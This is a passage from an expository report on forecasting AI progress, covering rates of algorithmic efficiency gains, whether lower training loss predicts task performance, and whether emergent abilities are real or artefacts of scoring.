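Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the 1980s and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, is more dismissive of language models. He thinks AI needs world models, systems that understand the physical world and can predict the consequences of actions, and he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds them. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that language models were not the future of AI. That summer, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he granted that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them essentially useless for real signals such as video or industrial sensor data. When Gamble asked him in *AI for the Real World* whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, he said "Absolutely no", but agreed that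 they were useful and had a market.

François Chollet, a software engineer who created the ARC puzzles in 2019, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. On this definition, a model that has practised every known exam may still have little intelligence. His puzzles were meant to test this with small visual patterns whose rules the solver must work out from a few examples. Language models did poorly on them for years. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of the original set in December 2024, Chollet accepted it as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, though not as general intelligence. He had identified the gap years before anyone narrowed it, but this had not enabled him to predict when that would happen.

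Sutskever and LeCun can likewise describe what a new method should achieve, which Popper's argument allows, but they can't predict from this when it will be found. They also disagree about the goal, since Sutskever wants machines that learn better from experience and LeCun wants machines that model the physical world. Both run companies whose value depends on their being right, which is a good reason to wait for results, though not to dismiss their arguments.

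### How the view could lose ground

A developer could test the argument about loss by publishing, before a large training run, a list of specific abilities that no smaller model has and the loss at which each should appear. If several such lists were right, Yudkowsky's remark would no longer hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts don't meet this standard, because they covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

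Sutskever would be wrong if a larger model, trained by methods already known in 2025, learned an unfamiliar job from about as much practice as a person needs. LeCun would be wrong if a language model could handle video and touch well enough to run a household robot. But people would have to agree beforehand which methods count as known. Otherwise a defender of this view could call whatever closed the gap a new idea, and a believer in scale could call it a new way to use compute. Sutskever himself said that the line between scaling and using one's resources better becomes ambiguous.

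No observation could refute Popper's point that people can't know a discovery in detail before they make it, but the point would matter less if researchers found that many methods each contribute a little and that their combined effect grows at a steady rate. A forecaster could then predict the total without knowing what any of the methods would be.

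## The view that discoveries are irregular singly but steady in total

Moore's law is the best-known forecast of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. For decades afterwards, chipmakers doubled it about every two years, using inventions that nobody could have listed in advance.

Many forecasters think AI training methods improve in the same way. Thousands of researchers try ideas, most of which fail, and each one that works saves some compute. If one company finds nothing this year, another will probably find something. Evidence from other kinds of software gives this view some support. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much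 as better hardware, mostly through small steps that formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Mixed-integer programming, a branch of mathematics used for scheduling, has one of the steadiest records. On the same hardware and a fixed set of 1,892 problems, commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The person who measured this ran a company that sold such a program, and averaging over so many problems smooths any curve, but a trend is unlikely to last 21 years by luck.

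Not all software improves like this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a review by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. Many had stagnated, and on moderately large problems only 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware. Grace also warned that people tend to measure the fields that are doing well. The rate of improvement in AI therefore has to be estimated from AI data.

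### Measuring progress at fixed performance

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test photographs. They stopped training each newer network once it reached that accuracy. They calculated the compute it had used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

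| Network | Efficiency (AlexNet = 1) | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.8× |

By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. The individual gains were uneven, but the doubling time was nearly the same, 17 months, when Hernandez and Brown used a more accurate network, ResNet-50, as the standard. Efficiency rose much faster in translation, where a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a model from three years earlier, a doubling every 6 months.

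The figure of 44 is uncertain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30. The figure also excludes any compute that AlexNet itself saved, which can't be measured because no earlier system could do what AlexNet did. Hernandez and Brown thought that new abilities might represent a further 100-fold gain or more, and that 44 was therefore probably too low. They raised the possibility of an "algorithmic Moore's law" for AI but left the question open.

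### Adding time to the scaling law

For language models, Ho and colleagues used published results instead of retraining old models. They collected the losses of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard samples of text, along with each model's size, training data and publication date. Then they took the 2022 scaling law and replaced the parameters N and the tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

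N_eff = N · e^(r(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(s(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and r and s are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. The fitting program finds the r and s that best explain why newer models have a lower loss than their size and data alone would predict. Effective data then doubles every (ln 2)/s years and effective parameters every (ln 2)/r years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate r + s. For example, if better methods doubled effective data every 12 months and effective parameters every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

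Ho and colleagues tried many versions of the formula and got a median doubling time of 7.5 months, or about a threefold gain every year. That rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than better methods did.

The doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 22.5 months. Over nine years, the slow end gives a factor of 28 and the fast end about 10^19. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fastest values, and noted that they had never directly observed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in their data. When they compared models with similar losses, the compute required halved much more slowly, every 12 to 17 months.

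A more basic problem with using this study as evidence of a steady rate is that its formula assumes one, by treating r and s as constants. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the rate change at the start of a chosen year. The estimates before and after the change were very different for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but only slightly different for other years. The team concluded there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said they had too little data to detect a smaller one.

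### Estimates from capability scores

To include some of the gains from post-training, Ho and colleagues estimated the rate again in 2025, this time with the capability scale behind the ECI. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same training method for models of several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate b for every other model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same yearly improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

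So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The 0.297 is a little more than half of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year on this scale, and compute accounts for the rest. But k comes from only three families with four models each, and the result depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because the less compute seems to help, the more of the progress the calculation attributes to better methods. The full range is from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

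Other researchers have used different data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models and divides out the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes that result as about 3× a year, alongside a guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model used to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging the trends gives 16× a year and another gives 60×. These figures describe how efficiently developers can reproduce existing abilities, which may be easier than reaching new ones.

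Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies by Ho and colleagues, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2× and 50×, though Ho warned that the guess might change for trivial reasons. The best argument for taking such numbers seriously is that very different methods all give a gain of several times a year, which Ho doubted was a coincidence. This agreement supports a fast average rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is steady.

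### Why many small discoveries give a steady total

Suppose discoveries arrive independently and at random, averaging λ a year, and each adds g to the natural logarithm of efficiency. (Efficiency gains multiply, so their logarithms add.) The number of discoveries in a year then follows a Poisson distribution with standard deviation √λ. The year's total gain in log efficiency therefore averages λg, with a standard deviation of g√λ.

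| | 100 discoveries a year, worth 0.01 each | 2 discoveries a year, worth 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the year | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Efficiency gain within one standard deviation | 2.5× to 3.0× | 1.3× to 5.5× |
| Chance of a year with no discoveries | practically zero | 14% |

Both columns have the same average, but a useful forecast for next year is possible only in the first. In the second, about one year in seven has no discoveries, and about one in seven has four or more, for a gain of at least 7.4×.

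Adding some small discoveries to the large ones doesn't make the yearly total much steadier. If an average year brings 50 discoveries worth 0.01 each and one worth 0.5, half of the progress comes from small steps, but the standard deviation of the yearly total is still about 0.5, almost all of it due to the large discoveries. A long record can't settle whether progress comes from many small discoveries or a few large ones, because luck evens out over time. Even an average of two large discoveries a year would give a ten-year total of 10 ± 2.2, which would look fairly steady on a chart.

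The view therefore depends on the total being spread across many discoveries, and there are signs that a few account for much of it. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone was worth a factor of 9.6, or about two years of average progress. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gain came from two changes.

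The calculation also assumes that discoveries are independent, which is not entirely true. A large number of discoveries protects a forecast from bad luck in individual projects, but not from a setback that affects all of them. For example, if a shortage of chips halved the number of experiments everywhere, 100 small discoveries a year might become 50.

### Forecasts built on the rate

The simplest way to use the rate is to extend it. In 2023 Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* took a historical rate from image recognition, 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5×) a year, and multiplied it by a factor for how well it might carry over to more powerful AI. The model also slowed progress as it approached an upper limit. It then multiplied the result by projected spending and hardware performance to estimate the effective compute available each year. This gave a 57% chance that there would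 be enough by 2030 for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, though Epoch AI stressed that the figure came from extrapolation and was not its overall judgement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does something similar with the ECI in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). In its model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points. Research adds more points at any given level of compute, at a rate the group calls "(currently) constant". That rate changes later in the model, as AI systems take over more of the research.

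Small changes in the assumed rate can move a forecast by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson that predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and training methods then both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with those faster rates the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### A residual, and a growing research effort

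All the estimates for language models measure compute and attribute any improvement it doesn't explain to better methods. Their makers admit that this is a weakness, because the unexplained residual includes a lot besides new algorithms. Ho suspects that most of it comes from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. It also includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but only because the larger model had already been trained. Tuning models to do well on benchmarks also inflates the residual.

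Some of the results are hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make the newer training method about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the similarity of the two models' algorithms. Estimates based on few data points can be absurd. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. These problems arise partly because the 2024 formula assumes that all companies' methods are equally good on any given date, although companies differ in skill. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower.

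Better data could fix some of these problems, but it wouldn't change the fact that research effort has grown throughout the record. Hernandez and Brown cite work by Bloom and colleagues showing that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research has also gained people and money. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought this growth had probably been important in sustaining the pace of progress. If a growing workforce produces the same gain each year, the average researcher contributes less over time.

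*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) models efficiency S as growing at a rate of R · S^(−β), where R is the research input and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and efficiency rises fivefold in a year, R must more than double to keep the growth rate from falling. METR assumes that the human workforce doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, which is roughly enough to keep the rate steady for moderate values of the other constants. After that, hiring slows sharply, and the pace depends much more on how much of the research AI can do.

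On this view, a slowdown in compute would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this assumption and acknowledges that others dispute it. If the assumption is right, a forecaster can't count on new methods to keep AI improving at the old rate when compute stops growing. If efficiency kept doubling on schedule for several years while the research effort stayed flat, that would be good evidence against the assumption.

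## Whether lower loss predicts performance on tasks

A forecaster who has estimated future compute and training methods still has to convert the expected loss into task scores. Researchers have tested several formulas for this, and so far the formulas work well for averages over many tasks and less well for single tasks.

### Chaining two formulas

The usual forecast has two steps: a scaling law predicts the loss, and a second formula turns the loss into a score. For the second step, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed an exponential curve. Written for accuracy instead of error, it is

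y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a fixed sample of text and y is the average accuracy over a set of tasks. The constant c is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls. b is the accuracy of a model that predicts text very badly, and a sets the size of the improvement. For a single task, researchers often use an S-shaped (logistic) curve instead. It starts near the score from guessing, climbs steeply over a narrow range of losses and levels off near the top.

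The steeper the second curve, the more an error in the first step matters. Suppose the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.94 and the finished model has a loss of 1.97, an error of 1.5%. With invented but plausible constants, the consequences are these:

| | Average over many tasks | One test with four choices per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at loss x | 0.15 + 2e^(−0.75x) | 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20(x − 1.9))) |
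| Forecast, from a loss of 1.94 | 61.7% | 48.3% |
| Result, at a loss of 1.97 | 60.6% | 39.8% |
| Error | about 1 point | about 8 points |

On the single test, the 1.5% error in the loss became a 21% error in the score. The average score is less sensitive to errors in the loss because different tasks improve steeply at different losses.

Errors of this size in the loss are easy to make. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of small runs. The fits agreed near the sizes in the samples but diverged at larger sizes, because each gave a different estimate of the floor. Forecasters also extrapolate the second curve, fitting it to small models and extending it to losses that none of them reached, so it can be wrong even when the loss forecast is perfect.

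### Forecasts that came close

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text datasets. They predicted the largest model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using smaller runs that took a twentieth of its compute. Runs with a three-hundredth of its compute were enough to predict its loss. They chose the 17 from 46 tasks, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat random guessing by ten percentage points, and they warned that performance on individual tasks could be hard to predict.

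Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict performance on individual tasks. They replaced the loss on general text with a task loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer to a question. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones.

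On four of the eight tests, including the broad exam benchmark MMLU, the forecasts were within two points of the actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was about four points. The worst forecasts were for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the predicted accuracy was about 17% off for both models. Much of that error came from the first step, which overestimated the task loss.

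When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on ordinary web text instead, the forecast error on ARC-Challenge for the smaller model fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the forecast error on MMLU for the larger one rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. So the best loss to use depends on the task, and a forecaster may not know which it is until the large model is finished. Forecasters do get some warning, because forecasts tended to be worse for tasks where a small model's task loss fluctuated more near the end of its training (a correlation of 0.82).

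Bhagia and colleagues' scoring method also helped. They took the full answer the model gave the highest probability instead of having it pick A, B, C or D, because models can't pick letters reliably until they have several billion parameters. In the lettered format, the small models' scores would have given the researchers little to extrapolate from.

Meta used the same two steps for Llama 3 in 2024. It predicted the probability of the correct answer from compute, then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that probability. According to Bhagia and colleagues, Meta reported this forecast for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, which makes it hard to tell how well the method would have worked on others.

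In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) inferred a few underlying abilities from the benchmark scores of public models, instead of training a set of small models, and used those abilities to predict performance on other tasks. They also registered predictions in advance and later checked them against models released after the first version of their paper, which is a better safeguard against choosing a fit that gives the hoped-for result than most studies have. They clarified that their predictions start from benchmark scores rather than compute, so someone who knows only how much compute a future model will use would first have to predict its scores.

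It is also possible to leave out the loss altogether, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's coding results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a similar formula,

−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. They fitted it to smaller runs and tested it on models with up to 17 billion parameters. The direct forecasts missed by 2.0% on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 6.4% and 6.7%. Krajewski and colleagues blamed compounding errors of the kind in the table above.

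When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy in a single step, their average error rose from about 4 points to more than 30. This contradicts the result from Krajewski and colleagues, possibly because the two teams set themselves different problems. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and forecast runs at most 6.7 times larger than those in the fit. Bhagia and colleagues varied the ratio, and their larger target used about 200 times the compute of the largest of their small models. Direct forecasts may work best when the target run is not much larger than the fitted runs and everything else is held constant.

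The 2.0% figure also seems to cover only the easier tests. Across all twelve benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues list an average error of 4.7%, and their forecast for grade-school maths problems was off by 5.6 points. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on maths and code stayed close to chance. A curve that predicts scores from compute therefore holds only for a particular mixture of training data.

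### The tasks that averages hide

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results of Gadre and colleagues and looked at all 46 tasks one at a time. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
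|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example by rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then climbs steeply |

The breakthrough tasks are especially awkward for a forecaster, because the flat part of the curve contains no hint of where the climb will begin. (For some tasks, a different way of scoring reveals earlier progress.)

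This result is consistent with the accurate forecast by Gadre and colleagues, which came from the same models. The forecast was for an average over tasks they had selected for showing early progress, and an average can follow a smooth trend even when many of the individual tasks don't. The 39% is also not a general rate, because no model in the data used more than about a fortieth of GPT-3's compute, and a task can look trendless because every model tested is too weak for it. For instance, Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that accuracy on exam mathematics stayed at about 20% while loss fell by 31%, but only in two old families of models.

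The relationship between loss and task performance can also depend on the validation text, on which researchers measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared these models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance when loss was measured on C4, but when it was measured on program code, the models trained on C4 performed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss.

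On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the models trained on RedPajama were ahead when the validation text was C4, but those trained on C4 were ahead when it was code. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, so training on it lowers the loss on code without helping as much with questions about ordinary passages.

OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss uses the company's own code as the validation text. If the mixture of training data changed between models, part of a fall in loss could come from more or better code in training. The fall would then be weaker evidence about abilities unrelated to programming.

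Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, were nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in data from another team, which used a version with a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second team's data because the team's models covered too narrow a range of losses. For a third test, the software listed the wrong answers as correct. Lourie, Hu and Cho therefore limited their conclusion to current practice. They pointed out that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train, and that training them became routine as people learned how to do it. Forecasts of task scores might improve in the same way.

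### Predictors that use more than the loss

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns from past runs how task scores tend to change during training. They trained it on 144 runs of open models, with scores recorded on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens of a validation text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

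The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the results falling within ranges meant to contain 80%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the logistic curves. It remained more accurate than the logistic curves on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained only on results from models with up to 1 billion.

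This supports the hope of Lourie, Hu and Cho that better technique would help, but it is less encouraging for loss as a predictor. About 90% of the improvement remained when Hu and colleagues gave the network only the earlier scores and no information about loss. Adding the probabilities of individual tokens helped but adding the average loss didn't, which suggests that averaging discards useful information. The method also can't forecast before a run begins, because it needs the first fifth of the run.

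In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on web text and by their performance on six harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and olympiad programming. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

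They did better by giving each model a written solution to the problem and measuring how closely its predictions matched the solution. For example, they measured how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable predictions, and how uncertain the model was at each point. A model that can't solve a problem may still rate the correct next step as likely when given the steps before it. A combination of such measures, fitted on some benchmarks and tested on others, raised the correlation to 0.81. An existing method that measures loss on expert solutions reached only 0.33, so measuring loss on more relevant text was not enough.

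In another experiment, Patel and colleagues used the early part of a single training run to predict accuracy on ten easier tests after 18 times as much training. Predictions from loss were no better than predictions from the amount of training, with typical errors of 5.9 and 5.5 points. The typical error was 2.4 points when they used their own measures.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

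In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and other colleagues argued in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss. They based this mainly on an earlier study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who had found that it held even when they changed a model's size, architecture, hyperparameters or the way it splits text into tokens.

Lourie and colleagues checked whether loss predicts performance on six multiple-choice tests, using models of 4 to 268 million parameters, some with randomly chosen architectures. On each test, models with the same loss scored about the same, although the scores were sometimes noisy. This is good evidence, but it is limited because some of the tests are probably too hard for such small models, and models that are guessing will get similar scores whatever their loss.

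If the claim is right, compute-equivalent gains measured in loss also apply to tasks, which makes the claim very useful for comparing training methods. Suppose a new architecture reaches a loss of 2.5 with half the compute of the old one. A developer could then expect it to need half the compute to reach every ability that goes with that loss, even without knowing what those abilities are.

Models with equal loss can have equal ability even if only 39% of tasks are predictable. For a particular task, all the models may lie on the same curve from loss to score, but that curve may be flat, jagged or even downward, so lying on it does not mean that anyone can predict their abilities.

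Lourie and colleagues concede that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and they recommend their method only for research that doesn't change the data. Yet Anson Ho suspects that better data is responsible for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, the correspondence fails for the improvements that have mattered most. Its dependence on data would also explain the weak correlation that Patel and colleagues found, since their 18 models came from six families with different training data and had undergone different post-training.

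### Larger models and longer tasks

The larger of the two models that Bhagia and colleagues forecast took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, only slightly more than GPT-3 in 2020. Sam McCandlish put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, a level about 250 times higher. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 shows that predictions can work at a larger scale, but it covered short Python problems. Companies rarely publish their forecasts, so outsiders have little evidence about whether predictions work for today's largest models.

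The tasks are a bigger concern than the scale. Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions, many of which have been easy for the leading models for years. Researchers choose them because small models can answer some of them. People now want to know whether a model can spend a day fixing a large program, a task on which small models score zero. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, and Patel and colleagues say they have not tried agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

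Long tasks also magnify forecasting errors. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs, while one that does so 99.5% of the time finishes 61%. A forecast that was off by half a point on single steps, which would be an excellent result in any of these studies, would therefore be off by 24 points on the whole job. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces this effect, but forecasters then have to predict how well they do that too.

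Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to models without post-training, which can raise scores without changing the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the best score, rather than the average, that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. The best score is more useful to someone worried about what the strongest models will do, but a better post-training method could still raise it.

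### Experiments that could settle the question

Forecasts published before a large run would be more informative if the developer compared loss with simpler predictors. The developer would make three forecasts for the same list of tasks, including long ones: one from the expected loss, one from compute alone and one from the scores of earlier models. If the forecasts from loss were the most accurate over several runs at different companies, a fall in loss would be good evidence of future abilities. If earlier scores predicted just as well, loss would add little, as in Hu and colleagues' study.

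Testing the claim about equal loss requires a different experiment. A developer could train two large models on the same data with different methods, stop each at the same loss, give both the same post-training and compare them on long tasks, then repeat the comparison with models trained on different data. If the scores matched in the first comparison but not in the second, forecasters could keep the same curve from loss to scores for a new architecture, but would have to refit it whenever developers changed the training data.

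## Whether sudden new abilities are real or come from the scoring

Tasks on which scores stay flat and then climb steeply as models grow are the hardest to forecast. Researchers have argued for years about whether the models' abilities really jump or whether the jump comes only from the scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes studies that use the word more loosely, for anything a model can do without explicit training, even if the ability appeared gradually.

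Some of the examples are tasks that a model does after seeing a few solved cases in its prompt. Others are techniques that help only models above a certain size. For instance, asking a model to write out its steps before answering a maths problem improved results only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more.

Arithmetic is the best-known example of an apparently sudden new ability. GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums began to rise at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute.

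The second example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so more scale was enough.

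On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more parameters and compute did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the training method, as do the constants in a scaling law.

### How steady progress can look sudden

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^30.

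| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The first column rises gently and the last one rises steeply. Someone counting wrong tokens would see steady progress, while someone marking whole answers would see a new ability. Errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, but assuming they are reproduces the shape of the published curves.

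A small test makes the effect stronger. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which would make it look unable to do the task.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scoring each answer by the number of edits needed to correct it replaced the jumps with smooth curves. With strict scoring but many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

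"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be weaker evidence that scoring causes the jumps if most of the tests used those two measures anyway. A more direct experiment deliberately produced jumps in small image networks. The networks improved smoothly at classifying single pictures, but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they were scored on getting several right in a row.

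The paper concludes only that some claimed sudden abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves open whether language models can have real ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's narrower claim better, because the experiments covered only a few model families and several of the models in the original examples were private.

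Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in models whose scores were still near chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Many of the examples are multiple-choice questions, which have no long answers in which errors can accumulate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. When they rescored LaMDA's answers this way, the jumps disappeared.

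However, a model's Brier score can fall without the model getting better at the task. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 70%, with 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. A second model gives every option 25% and scores 0.75. Its score is lower only because it is less overconfident.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested versions saved throughout training on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of maths word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Models of different sizes followed the same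 curve of performance against loss.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Before the threshold, the Brier score fell only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by treating all four options as equally likely.

Bhagia and colleagues found that small models often struggle to answer with a letter, which might explain some of this. It can't explain all of it, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues think the four tasks are just harder. But they didn't report smoother measures for the maths problems, and scores on all four tasks climbed gradually after the threshold. Their result is good evidence that an ability can have a starting point, but weaker evidence that it arrives all at once. The value of 2.2 applies only to their mixture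 of text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

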